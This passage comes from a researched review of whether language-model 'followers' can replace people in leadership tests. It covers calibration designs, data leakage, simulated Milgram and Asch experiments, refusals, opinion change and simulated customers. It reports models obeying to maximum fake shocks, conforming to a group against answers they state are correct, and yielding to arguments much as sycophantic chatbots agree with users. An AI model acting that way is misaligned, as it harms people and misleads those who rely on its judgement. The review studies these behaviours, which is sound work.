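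Software can do this calculation. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) gives an example with a budget of $5,000, human responses at $5 and simulated ones at one cent. The recommended split, 970 human and 7,500 simulated responses, cuts the standard error (the typical error of the estimate) from 0.060 to 0.043. Spending the whole budget on people would buy only 30 more human responses. The data are invented, with a fairly high correlation between simulated and human answers, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show how much a real study would gain. Human responses also cost 500 times as much as simulated ones here, compared with about 5 times as much for Weidmann and colleagues.

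### What the correction assumes

The leaders who take both tests and those who take only the simulated one must be random samples of the same population. This is hard to achieve. In the 249-leader experiment, 38% of the people who started with simulated teams did not complete both tests. If those who turn up for sessions with human teams are more diligent than the rest, the mean score from those sessions will be too high, and the correction will remove at most part of the error.

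Both groups must also take the same simulated test, with the same model and prompt, and the model must not have been trained on the study's human results. An unannounced model update during data collection would spoil the comparison.

The value of r is an estimate. If fifty leaders take both tests and the correlation is 0.67, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.80. Van Loon and Kanopka advise splitting the human-tested group in two and using each half to set the weight λ for the other, so that λ is never applied to the same results used to set it. A badly chosen λ wastes money but doesn't bias the result.

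Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic objection to calibration, their preferred method. Measuring the simulation's errors takes a fair number of human results, and a researcher who has that many may be able to answer the question without any simulation. Calibration is most attractive when human tests are expensive and a small gain in precision matters.

The method also corrects only the average, not any one leader's score. If Dana has taken only the simulated test, results from the fifty managers who took both can improve the forecast of her result with human teams, but they can't show whether her own simulated score is inaccurate.

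Unlike a human leader, the same AI model can take the test hundreds of times, and its average score over those attempts is meaningful. The r in the formula would then be the correlation, across puzzles, between the model's scores with human followers and its scores with simulated ones. This correlation is unknown, and the 0.67 is no guide to it because that figure describes differences between people. If a simulated test costs $1 and a human test still costs $114, the mixed design would break even at an r of about 0.19, but measuring r requires running the human tests.

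### Why past agreement may not carry over

Sceptics doubt that agreement between simulated and human results in one study is good evidence of agreement in the next. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language models play people who interact, for example by spreading news on an imitation of Twitter. Fifteen of the studies relied entirely on subjective judgements of whether the simulation seemed realistic, and 22 used such judgements as their main test. In some of them, another language model made the judgement. Most studies ran their simulation only once, although the same prompt can produce different results each time.

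In their view, a comparison with human data must also measure the right thing. A simulation of how a platform's algorithm affects its users should reproduce what people share and whom they follow, and showing that the simulated posts read like real ones does little to support it. An earlier version of the review, Larooij and Törnberg's *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), uses the simulation researcher Sargent's standard that a model's output must be accurate enough for its intended purpose in all the situations in which people intend to use it. Sargent calls this operational validity, a term with an unrelated meaning in personnel selection.

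The 249-leader experiment does well on the first half of that standard, since its purpose was to rank leaders and the researchers checked the ranking against human teams. It does less well on the second half, because its followers only had to report clues. Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models can behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training data, so a good match with human teams on a familiar task is weak evidence that the match would hold on an unfamiliar one.

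When a task is familiar, the model may have read about the experiment. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make this argument against a study of the naming game. In that study, language models changed partners from round to round and chose between labels such as F and J, gaining 100 points if they matched their partner and losing 50 if they didn't. Populations of models gradually settled on one label, as groups of people do in similar experiments, and the experimenters concluded that the models had developed a social convention of their own.

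Barrie and Törnberg described the rules to 14 models and asked what the set-up resembled, what the best move was after a match and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating the matching choice as the best move. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. An observer therefore could not distinguish a model that behaves like a person from one that draws on descriptions of human behaviour in its training data, because both would produce the same results. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, because its structure remains recognisable. A completely new game would avoid the problem, but researchers would then need new human results to compare with the models'.

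In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the experiments, point out that recognising a game does not prove that recall drives the choices in it. When they asked the models about the set-up, every model assumed it was playing against a single partner. The models' stated strategy was to keep repeating the first successful choice. In a large population this would hinder agreement, because different pairs start by agreeing on different labels, so it can't explain why whole populations converged. A small group of models that always chose another label could also overturn an established convention, which shouldn't happen if the others were repeating an outcome they remembered.

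Flint Ashery and colleagues have a good case that the models were reacting to events in the game, but models can do that without reacting as people would. Some of the best evidence against recall is behaviour peculiar to particular models. For example, populations of Meta's Llama 3.1 abandoned an established convention without any pressure to do so. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such groups in place of people. The researchers also concede that recall may spoil other experiments, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. When they informally asked models about their choices in that game, most said that they had relied on the published literature.

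In leadership tests, the argument from recall threatens some findings much more than others. Psychologists have studied hidden-profile tasks since 1985, and a model's training data may well include the finding that groups neglect clues only one member holds. A simulated follower that withholds such a clue may be repeating that finding. Weidmann and colleagues' newly written puzzles rule out memorised solutions, although a model could still recognise the type of puzzle. Their main result is safer because it concerns differences between leaders. GPT-4o could not have learned from its training data which of 249 strangers would do well with human teams, so recall can't account for the correlation of 0.67. Recall is a much more likely explanation when simulated followers reproduce the average result of a famous study, such as one on obedience.

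Hullman and colleagues report that only one of 53 studies comparing language models with human participants tested the models' predictions on new scenarios. They also describe a way to limit the problem of memorisation without knowing what a model was trained on. The researcher first lists every scenario of interest, then picks some at random to run with people. For a leadership test, the list might contain 200 puzzles that vary in team size, time limit and number of private clues, with 20 chosen for human teams. Because the 20 are chosen at random, the simulation's accuracy on them gives a fair estimate, with a margin of error, of its accuracy on all 200, even if the model has memorised some of them.

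This answers the sceptics only for the 200 puzzles on the list. The list doesn't include a team whose members have a reason to refuse the leader's instructions, so a researcher has to test people again to learn how well simulated followers imitate that team. Larooij and Törnberg would accept such a limited result, since they name reliable results within a bounded setting as one way forward for the field. They also see a role for simulations in trying out ideas at an early stage. Vaid and Whillans take a similar view of early-stage use, and they also want the final evidence to come from people.

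## Whether simulated followers obey and conform as people do

Followers who obey their leader or go along with their team make a leader's job easier, but they can also help a bad leader carry out a bad decision. The experiment with 249 leaders tested neither obedience nor conformity. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who have put language models through two psychology experiments, Stanley Milgram's on obedience to authority and Solomon Asch's on conformity to a group.

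### The simulated Milgram experiment

In Milgram's experiment, an experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to move up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the learner was an actor who pounded on the wall after the 300-volt shock and then stopped answering. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants continued to the last switch.

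Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, simulated this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives. They wrote an introduction describing the laboratory and ran the simulation 100 times, each time with a different name for the participant. Every shock level then went as follows:

1. The program adds a few lines giving the voltage and the learner's behaviour, and then the participant's name.
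2. The model continues the text by describing what the participant does.
3. Under a separate prompt, the model judges whether the first sentence of that description shows the participant quitting or refusing to give the shock.
4. If the participant quits, the run ends. If the participant refuses, the program adds one of the experimenter's stock replies, such as "please continue", and repeats the level. The run also ends if four such replies fail.

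In 75 of the 100 runs, the simulated participant obeyed to the end, compared with 65% of the 40 people in Milgram's original experiment. With so few people in the original, the ten-point gap could easily be chance. Of the 25 simulated participants who stopped early, 23 did so after the 300-volt shock, when many of Milgram's participants also began to resist.

The individual records are less lifelike. One simulated participant ran out of the room in a panic at 405 volts, but the program moved on to 420 volts, where he refused five times. Another ended the experiment by pressing a red stop button that the model invented. The total of 75 therefore depends partly on how the model classified its own writing.

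GPT-3's training data almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's experiment, so Aher and colleagues also invented a new scenario. The participant monitors a sleepy driver and, whenever the driving becomes dangerous, presses a button that briefly submerges the driver in water. After 20 submersions the driver pulls over and honks the horn, and after two more there is silence. Again, 75 of 100 simulated participants obeyed to the end.

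This is good evidence that the model wasn't just repeating Milgram's text. The model could still have drawn on its plot, since the new scenario keeps the repeated punishment, the protesting victim and the insistent experimenter, and Aher and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. There is also no human result for the driver scenario, so it is unknown whether 75 matches what people would do.

Even in Milgram's shock experiment, people's obedience varies with the setup. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went to the maximum voltage. Obedience varied with how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, and with the distance between experimenter and participant. Milgram's preparation may also partly explain the 65% rate. According to work by Russell cited in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026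 critique of social psychology, Milgram repeatedly adjusted the procedure to get high obedience.

For a leadership test, the differences between versions of Milgram's experiment matter more than the 65% obedience rate, because leaders also differ in how directive and consistent they are. Aher and colleagues' experimenter followed a fixed script, so their result cannot show whether simulated followers would respond to such differences.

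Newer models have also continued to the final stage of obedience experiments. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) tested 11 models. The researcher Ziv Ben-Zion told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist that in a separate study of 80 runs, 79% of the AI agents continued to the final stage. If a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human, so the 79% partly reflects an instruction that removed one of the models' reasons for stopping.

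### What happens when the prompt names the experiment

Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line, after several others in the room, all working for the experimenter, had given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but people gave the group's answer 36.8% of the time. A meta-analysis of 44 close replications found an average rate of 25%. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) found a rate of 33% in Bern, and 25% when correct answers earned money.

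Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate a model's response to the group from its recall of Asch's experiment. The study used PsyAgentBench, a set of classic experiments adapted for language models. Five scripted participants give the wrong answer before the model replies. The prompt either describes the task as a replication of Asch's experiment or presents the same task as routine. The model has to match either Asch's lines or invented strings of symbols. It is given no persona, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or a disagreeable one that describes it as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing.

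The table shows how often, in per cent, each model gave the group's wrong answer. The two Llama models are from Meta, and gpt-oss-120B is an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not named, lines, no persona | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Named, lines, no persona | 0.0 | 0.4 | 83.3 |
| Named, symbols, no persona | 0.8 | 0.0 | 39.2 |
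| Named, lines, agreeable | 10.0 | 46.2 | 96.7 |
| Named, symbols, agreeable | 2.2 | 3.8 | 85.8 |

gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed more than twice as often as people, who conformed 37% of the time in Asch's study. In some replies the model stated the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. The name may have worked as an instruction, since it contains the word "conformity". Bose hasn't yet tested whether a wrong name would produce the behaviour that goes with that name.

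Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46.2% of the time when the experiment was named and one sentence about agreeableness was added, but 3.8% of the time on the invented symbols. The first figure alone could easily be misread as a fair imitation of people. The difference is what one would expect if the model was recalling Asch's experiment, although the Llama models also had more trouble matching the symbols than gpt-oss-120B did, which makes the comparison less clear.

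The persona sentence also affected conformity far more than the corresponding trait seems to in people. The agreeable persona raised Llama 3.3 70B's conformity on the line-judging task from 0.4% to 46.2%, while the disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models. Franzen and Mader found no convincing link between agreeableness and conformity in people, though an earlier study of students rating cartoons found one. The models most likely treated the persona sentence as an order, since praise for group harmony in a prompt is more or less an instruction to agree with the group.

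PsyAgentBench is a limited, single-author study. It tests only open-weight models, and four of its five completed experiments used gpt-oss-120B alone. All runs used the same temperature setting, and each experiment had only one textbook scenario and one invented scenario. The gap between 0% and 83.3% is much too large to be chance, but it may not carry over to other models, and the two Llama models did not show it.

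Whether a model recognises a study doesn't fully explain how well it reproduces the human results. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether they recognised the studies they had just taken part in. One study had shown that people are more likely to call a side effect of a decision intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. DeepSeek V3.2 identified that study every time and gpt-oss-120B only 5% of the time, but both reproduced the human result almost perfectly. In the trust game, where one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back, DeepSeek identified the source in 95% of runs and gpt-oss in 65%, but both reproduced the human results poorly. Researchers therefore can't show that a simulated follower is realistic by checking that it doesn't recognise the test.

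### Refusals remove cases from the sample

Bose also asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, a standard test of whether people favour their own group. With no persona, the model refused in 10% to 24% of cases, depending on the version. With an agreeable or disagreeable persona, it refused in less than 5%. Naming the experiment raised refusals when the groups were fans of the painters Klee and Kandinsky, but lowered them when a coin toss had assigned people to groups with nonsense names.

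At first, Bose's software counted these refusals as unreadable answers because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model's text used curly ones. Many studies discard unreadable answers, and doing so here would have left only the cases in which the model took part. The favouritism that Bose measured comes from such a sample, and a different proportion of cases is missing in each condition.

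How a researcher handles safety refusals could reverse the result of a leadership test. Suppose two leaders each give the same questionable order to 100 simulated followers. Under the blunt leader, 24 followers produce a standard safety refusal, 57 comply and 19 object in character. Under the friendly leader, 2 produce the refusal, 66 comply and 32 object in character. If the researcher drops the refusals, the blunt leader gets 75% compliance (57 of 76) and the friendly leader 67% (66 of 98). If the researcher counts every follower, the friendly leader gets more compliance, 66% to 57%.

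Counting every refusal as disobedience may also be a mistake. People sometimes refuse an order because it is wrong, and a simulated follower that does the same is behaving realistically. But a refusal that comes from a model's safety training may have little to do with the person it is playing. The best policy is to record refusals separately and report the result with and without them.

Safety training probably also explains why models go to the end of a shock experiment but refuse much milder requests. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave six models roles such as manager and employee, or head chef and sous chef. One character then made a request that models ought to refuse, such as asking for a dirty joke. The models complied with 5% to 8% of requests from the junior character and 7% to 12% of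 those from the senior one, a difference of only 2 to 4 percentage points.

Such low compliance could make an AI leader look harmless in a test of whether it can organise something harmful, because the test must include orders that models learn to refuse.

### Conformity in frontier models

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six much newer models in October 2026, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models had to fill in the missing word in each of ten sentences, a task that suits a language model better than judging lines. In one sentence, Anna can't shake a feeling of ____ when she sees trigonometry problems in her exam.

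Each model first completed each sentence 100 times. The researchers then made multiple-choice questions pairing two words, for example the word the model had given most often and an alternative, and asked each question 100 times without showing any other answers. They then added answers from 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants, who all chose the word the model had picked less often, and asked the question another 100 times for each group size. The conformity shift is the increase in how often the model chose the group's word. It measures change from the model's baseline, whereas Asch's 37% is the share of answers that followed the group.

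With ten other participants, the average shift depended on the word the group chose:

| The group's word, compared with the model's favourite | Average shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often used itself | 49 |
| A word it never used, with nearly the same meaning | 30 |
| A word it never used, with a partly similar meaning | 24 |
| A word it never used, with a very different meaning | 0 |

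For the sentence about Anna, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety" when it answered alone. It switched in 96 of 100 trials when five others said "anxiety", but never when they said "excitement". Averaged over models and sentences, the shifts grew with group size up to five and then hardly changed. For words the models often used themselves, the shift with ten others ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

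This partly agrees with PsyAgentBench. In both studies, models that hadn't been told the name of the experiment almost never adopted a clearly wrong answer. But when the group's answer was plausible, the frontier models conformed readily even without the name. PsyAgentBench therefore doesn't show that models conform only when the prompt names the experiment. Bose's tests without the name had one obviously right answer, so they could not have detected this kind of conformity.

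Older results fit the same pattern. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), Llama 3 8B answered factual questions less accurately as more participants gave the same wrong answer, but not when the participants disagreed. Factual questions leave a model more room for doubt than comparing lines does.

People, like the models, follow others when several answers are reasonable, which is often sensible. People also follow a group that is plainly wrong, but in these tests the models did so only when the prompt named the experiment. A simulated team would therefore be too easy to lead in one respect, because the leader would rarely have to break up a false consensus on an obvious matter. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou had no human participants, so their study doesn't show whether people would have switched words as often as the models did.

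A leader may still influence how much simulated followers conform. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether to display an apple or a banana, a question with no right answer. The prompt gave each model a private preference and then the opposite opinions of other members. Four of the six conformed more when the ballot showed their names than when it was secret, and five conformed more when the vote would affect a later evaluation. A leader makes both of these choices in a real meeting, and people also conform more in public. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed every time in the named ballot, so adding an evaluation could not raise its rate.

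### When the ranking of leaders could still be right

In these experiments, the prompt, the model's knowledge of the experiment and its safety training often changed compliance more than anything a leader might do. In PsyAgentBench, a scripted colleague asked the model for something costly, in some cases after doing it a favour. The model complied every time with an agreeable persona and almost never with a disagreeable one, whether or not it had received the favour. With either persona, a leader would have gained nothing by earning the team's goodwill first. Without a persona, the favour raised compliance in one version of the task and lowered it in another.

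Defenders of simulated followers can reply that ranking validity doesn't require the right average. Suppose that for every leader:

simulated compliance = a + b × (human compliance)

If b is positive, the ranking is the same in both settings, however much a shifts the average. The invented figures below show the percentage of orders that followers obey. In the second column of figures, a is 50 percentage points and b is 0.5.

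| Leader | People | Simulated, too obedient | Simulated, agreeable persona | Simulated, refusals triggered by Ben's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Ben | 50 | 75 | 100 | 45 |
| Cleo | 40 | 70 | 100 | 70 |

The overly obedient followers still rank the leaders correctly. With the agreeable persona, everyone complies, so the ranking disappears. In the last column, Ben happens to use a phrase that triggers safety refusals, which lowers a only for him and drops him to last place. The same could happen if the model associated one leader's wording with a famous experiment.

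Even when simulated teams rank leaders in the same order as human teams, a small b makes that ranking harder to detect. If each leader gives 18 orders, one to each of three followers in six teams, human teams would put Ben ahead of Cleo about 73% of the time, and simulated teams about 63%, because the gap between the two leaders is 5 points instead of 10. Running more simulated teams would solve this problem, but it wouldn't restore a ranking that has vanished or changed.

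There is little evidence that b is positive for obedience. The correlation of 0.67 in the 249-leader experiment is encouraging, but the followers there had no reason to disobey. The small effect of rank and the larger effect of public voting both go in the expected direction. However, Liu and colleagues compared the sizes of effects from 12 classic studies in people and in simulated participants, and found that the simulations did not reliably reproduce which effects were large and which were small. The correlation was never above 0.31 for any combination of model and prompt, while a perfect human replication would have reached about 0.93. This evidence is indirect because it compares effects across different experiments rather than leaders on one task, but it counts against using simulated followers to decide which way of giving orders works best.

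A direct test would have the same leaders give human and simulated teams an order that the followers have some reason to resist. A simpler first step would be to script the leader in a newly invented scenario and vary only the features that mattered in Milgram's experiments, such as how directive and consistent the leader is. If those changes shifted simulated followers' compliance in the same direction as people's, and compliance stayed well away from 0% and 100%, it would be worth trying to rank leaders by how often their followers obey.

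## Whether simulated followers disagree and hold out as people do

Followers can resist a leader without refusing an order. They may doubt the plan, answer curtly, dodge the question, or listen politely and stay unconvinced. The obedience and conformity experiments provide little evidence of this, because they mostly record whether a participant gave in. Better evidence comes from studies that put models in the same situations as people and examine how both change their minds or deal with an unhelpful customer-service agent.

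### Which arguments change a simulated follower's mind

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite counterarguments and mark any reply that changes their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models then played the poster, read each reply separately and decided whether it had changed their view.

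To compare the models' decisions with the posters', the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Half of these replies had succeeded, so a model that guesses at random would agree with the posters 50% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with them 58.9% of the time, for a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, agreed about 54% of the time, for a kappa of 0.079.

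These figures are very low, but they don't show that people would have done better. The study gave the models no information about the posters beyond the post, and it recruited no people to make the same guesses.

The published error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted 32.5% of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 79.6%, while the posters had accepted 50%. The same leader could therefore face a stubborn team or a pliable one, depending on which model plays the followers. Mixing models within a team probably wouldn't solve this problem, because the models agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters.

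The wording of the prompt mattered just as much. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight predicted more resistance, and Gemini's acceptance rate fell from 79.6% to 20.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster faces the argument directly and tends to give way, much as chatbots often agree with their users. Anyone simulating a follower named Dana has to choose between telling the model that it is Dana and asking it what Dana would say, and this choice could easily affect the result more than anything the leader does.

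The models also responded to different kinds of argument than people did. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 41.7% of posters but only 24.3% of models on average, though there were only about 60 such replies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The models gave more weight than people to credibility, meaning personal experience, expertise or cited authorities. Replies that combined credibility with reasoning and emotion persuaded 57.1% of posters and 65.9% of models. People favoured replies that brought in something new, while models favoured those that stayed close to the wording of the original post.

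If the same is true in teams, simulated followers will score a leader who wins over doubters with sympathy too low, and one who cites credentials too high. The experiment with 249 leaders found some similar evidence about warmth. But the ChangeMyView result may not carry over to teams, because posters there have asked strangers to argue with them, which few employees do, and the models had no personas and saw only one reply at a time.

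### Why the starting opinion matters

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) matched each simulated person to a real one. They asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated their agreement again. Six models then simulated every participant, using a prompt that included the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and starting opinion.

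Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias in the final opinions, but errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. If one person's opinion moves two points and another's doesn't move, a model that moves each by one point would get the average right but be wrong about both people. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average bias, at 0.01 points, but missed individual participants' final opinions by 0.82 points on average. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, missed by 0.64.

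All six models made roughly the mistake in this example. People kept their original opinion more often than the models did, but moved further when they changed it. This could matter a lot in a leadership test, where the leader sends many messages. A simulated follower that shifts its opinion slightly each time will eventually agree if the leader keeps talking, while a person might not move until the leader finds the right argument. The experiment had only one round of comments, so it doesn't show whether the small shifts would add up.

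The models did much worse when they had to infer the starting opinions from the rest of the persona. They put too few people at the extremes, and all six models' final opinions were systematically wrong. Three comments rarely change anyone's view much, so a model given the starting opinion has most of the information it needs to predict the final one. Age, job and personality are poor substitutes for the starting opinion. They barely predicted which participants would change their minds, and removing them from the prompt made no consistent difference in the three models Pohl and colleagues tested this way.

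A researcher who wants a simulated team to resist a reorganisation should ask real employees what they think of it and give their answers to the simulated followers. Even then, the simulation may become less accurate as the conversation goes on, a risk Pohl and colleagues call "simulation drift". After the first exchange, the follower's opinion is the model's own estimate, and every later exchange builds on it.

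The models were also poor at predicting which comments people found convincing. The average match between a participant's ranking and a model's was between −0.04 and 0.02, on a scale from −1 (the reverse ranking) to 1 (the same ranking). Participants disagreed considerably with each other, so perhaps nobody could have predicted their rankings well. But the models tended to prefer the same comments regardless of whom they were playing. A leader could probably persuade a whole simulated team with one good argument, whereas each member of a human team might need a different one.

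Some models reacted to wording that made little difference to people. Half the participants saw a statement in favour of a universal basic income and half saw one against it. Among Gemini 3 Flash's simulated participants, support fell by 0.54 points with the statement in favour and by 0.05 with the one against. Among people, it fell by 0.43 and 0.36. Two leaders who put the same proposal in opposite terms might therefore get different results from simulated followers because of wording that would hardly affect a human team.

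### How simulated customers differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares models with people in longer conversations. In the study, 451 people and 31 models played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of AI customer-service agents. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers compared the customers' style, how much information they gave and when, how they expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification, and how they reacted to errors.

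GPT-4o was much more polite than people when it played a customer. Words such as "please", "thanks" and "sorry" appeared in 49.0% of its messages and 15.3% of people's. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. When an agent handling a return asked for a name and postcode, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o opened with "Sure!" and answered in full sentences. GPT-4o completed the return in three turns, and the person took eight.

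Simulated customers also put more detail into their messages and complained less than people did. In one task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The human customer bluntly repeated that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right one and suggested something else the agent could do in the meantime.

All this made the agent look better than it was. It completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, and most of the general-purpose models gave it a higher score than people did. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users gave it lower scores, probably because they couldn't follow the task instructions. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9.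 The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.9.

A subordinate has to keep working with the leader, who may influence their pay, whereas a customer seeking a refund owes the agent nothing and can leave. Real subordinates may therefore be politer than real customers and keep more of their objections to themselves. GPT-4o's politeness might be less of a fault in a simulated follower than in a simulated customer, but its readiness to volunteer information might be a greater one. The gap of 14 percentage points is evidence that cooperative simulations can inflate scores, but it can't be used to estimate how much they would inflate a leader's.

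### Attempts to build resistance in

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to be difficult. In the customer study, this was tried with GPT-5 Mini on 50 of the tasks. The new prompt told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Share of customers' messages containing | People | Usual prompt | Resistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
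| Polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotion or frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The model became less polite, but it expressed too much uncertainty and showed less frustration than before. Its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The experiment was small, and a better prompt might improve the result. The people playing customers hardly ever expressed frustration and resisted mostly by giving short, unhelpful answers, though they had little reason to get angry because they were only acting.

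A more ambitious approach gives the simulated person a reason to resist. *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ResistClient, a simulated therapy client for training counsellors. Its persona describes the client's problem, the history behind it, what set it off recently, what keeps it going and what helps. Before each reply, the model reasons about what in that profile makes the client likely to resist, how the counsellor's last remark would feel, and how to react. The client can cooperate or show one of five types of resistance, including avoidance, defensiveness and attempts to control the session.

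Published counselling transcripts rarely contain resistance, partly because researchers leave out difficult sessions to comply with privacy rules. The team therefore had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 1,849 real Chinese-language sessions, adding resistance where a counsellor's remark touched on a client's vulnerability. They trained a small model on the rewritten sessions, then trained it further on experts' ratings of its reasoning and replies.

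Counsellors gave ResistClient 2.39 out of 3 for realism. An older simulator that simply made clients unreceptive was about as uncooperative but scored 2.01, partly because it kept resisting in the same way. This is some evidence that motives make resistance more believable, but it isn't conclusive, because ResistClient also had special training and only four counsellors took part in the project's annotation and evaluation. They were also judging whether the resistance looked real, which is easier to achieve than making it respond to a counsellor as a real client's would.

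### One mechanism, step by step

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuArena, a simulation that comes closer to leadership. An AI persuader has up to ten turns to win over a simulated listener whose motives it can't see. Each listener resists for one of four reasons: a firm belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of being pushed, or mixed feelings. The 120 test scenarios include workplace disputes.

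In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer, Elena Hartley, must persuade Marcus Webb, who runs critical care, to replace a sepsis protocol he helped pioneer. An accreditation review is six weeks away. In his hidden profile, Webb firmly believes in his own method and has little trust in Hartley's goodwill. He is also keeping secret that his protocol contributed to two complications last year, and he fears that a change would reopen the case. Any hint that the change is administrative makes him resist more.

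On every turn, the model playing Webb works through these checks and stops at the first that applies:

1. If Hartley's last two or more turns brought only repetition, pressure or evasion, Webb ends the conversation without a decision.
2. If she hasn't yet made a concrete request, he keeps talking.
3. If the request conflicts with his values, he rejects it.
4. If the request is reasonable in principle, his answer depends on his concerns. He accepts if she has resolved them all, and accepts conditionally if only an outside fact remains to be checked. He rejects the request if a core concern remains and her last turn did nothing about it. Otherwise he restates the concern and continues.
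5. If he needs time to think, he ends the conversation undecided.

Only the third rejection is final, and after a conditional acceptance, Hartley has about two more exchanges to secure full acceptance.

Suppose Hartley opens by asking Webb to sign because the accreditors require it by a deadline. This is her most truthful argument, but it is also the one that hurts her most. Webb rejects the request because she hasn't addressed his main objection, that the trials behind the new protocol studied different patients. If she repeats the deadline twice, he walks away. If she starts by asking what worries him, check 2 keeps him talking, and results from patients like his could then resolve the objection.

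The program relies on the model to read the conversation and follow the instructions in Webb's profile, rather than keeping a running score of his resistance. To see whether this worked, the researchers repeatedly asked the listener questions such as whether it felt more open to the proposal. They asked these questions outside the conversation and didn't show the persuader the answers. For every persuader tested in PersuArena, at least 15% of turns made the listener less receptive, but nobody checked whether those turns would have had the same effect on people.

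### Scoring leaders against the designer's theory

A leader's success with Webb depends on rules that PersuArena's designers wrote. The rules draw on established psychology, but the designers chose details such as how many repetitive turns Webb will tolerate, and they did not ask people to validate the profiles. If real doctors respect a frank statement about the deadline, leaders will do worse on the test for using an approach that works.

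PersuArena's results show how this could happen. The researchers trained a small model as a persuader by rewarding it for success with the simulated listeners. It won full acceptance in 52.5% of the scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained model. It learned to ask questions first, then propose detailed plans and ask for a commitment. That may be good advice for persuading people, but the rules also reward it, and every persuader's prompt already recommended asking before arguing. Liu, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that success partly measures how well a persuader follows this advice.

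Scores also depended on which model played the listener. With the same rules, the trained persuader's acceptance rate ranged from 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna, though it beat the untrained persuaders in every case. But all the listeners followed the same theory of resistance, so their agreement on the best persuader can't show that the theory is right.

A good reply to this objection is to fit simulated resistance to recordings of real people. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) does this for simulated customers, using 495 conversations from the human study of airline and retail tasks. A program writes a varied set of personas, and a model plays them. Software measures 19 features of each conversation, such as message length, politeness and pushback. The program scores well if its conversations are hard to tell from human ones and cover the range of human behaviour.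 Another model repeatedly edits the program to improve its score.

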